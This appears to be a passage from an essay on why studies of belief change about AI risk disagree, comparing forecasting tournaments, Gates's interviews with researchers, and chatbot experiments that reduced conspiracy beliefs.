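Adversarial collaboration sometimes changes beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried it in various fields reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars had often run new studies together, so they had new results to react to. The forecasters had only arguments, and the events that might settle their disagreement were years away.

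The people Gates interviewed had more to learn than the sceptics in the 2023 study. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and Gates had the impression that those who had never thought about AGI were the most likely to revise their views. Newcomers also changed their views most at the Harvard event. The sceptics in the 2023 study had already met the main arguments in the tournament, so 80 more hours may have added little new. Gates's interviewees also heard only one side of the case, whereas the forecasters heard replies to each argument.

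Having committed to a forecast may also have discouraged people in the forecasting studies from changing their minds. They wrote down a number and defended it in front of rivals, so a large change would have looked like a defeat. Researchers who talked privately with a friendly interviewer had no forecast to defend. But superforecasters are known for readily revising their numbers, and nobody has run the same debate with and without visible forecasts, so this explanation remains a guess.

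The results may differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Gates asked whether people had changed their minds about anything, while the forecasting studies recorded the probability of one extreme outcome. After the 2023 study, a concerned participant called Quentin wrote that the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point was how long it may take to build AI into the economy. If Gates had asked him about a lasting effect on his beliefs, he might well have said yes. A researcher who went from "never" to "in 300 years" would have changed their mind by Gates's measure, but their forecast for 2100 would stay the same. The interviews and the debates may therefore have affected people to a similar degree.

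Conversations with chatbots could test this more easily, because a researcher can give thousands of people the same interviewer and assign some of them to discuss another subject for comparison. Psychologists have already used this method on conspiracy theories, and belief fell substantially and durably when an AI responded to the evidence each believer gave. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* reports that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. These results may not carry over to doubts about losing control of AI, because those doubts are mostly forecasts, while conspiracy theories usually rest on checkable claims about the past. The podcast guests who disagreed about these forecasts seldom disagreed about present facts.

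Ratings from people who use a campaign group's chatbot are much weaker evidence than such an experiment would be. The users chose to open it, and those who found it annoying may have left before rating it. People can also rate an argument highly without changing their minds, as AI Impacts' participants did with an argument about music that hardly moved them. A canvasser's account of street conversations has similar faults, since it leaves out everyone who walked past and the canvasser is judging their own success. Such accounts can still be useful for collecting objections in people's own words.
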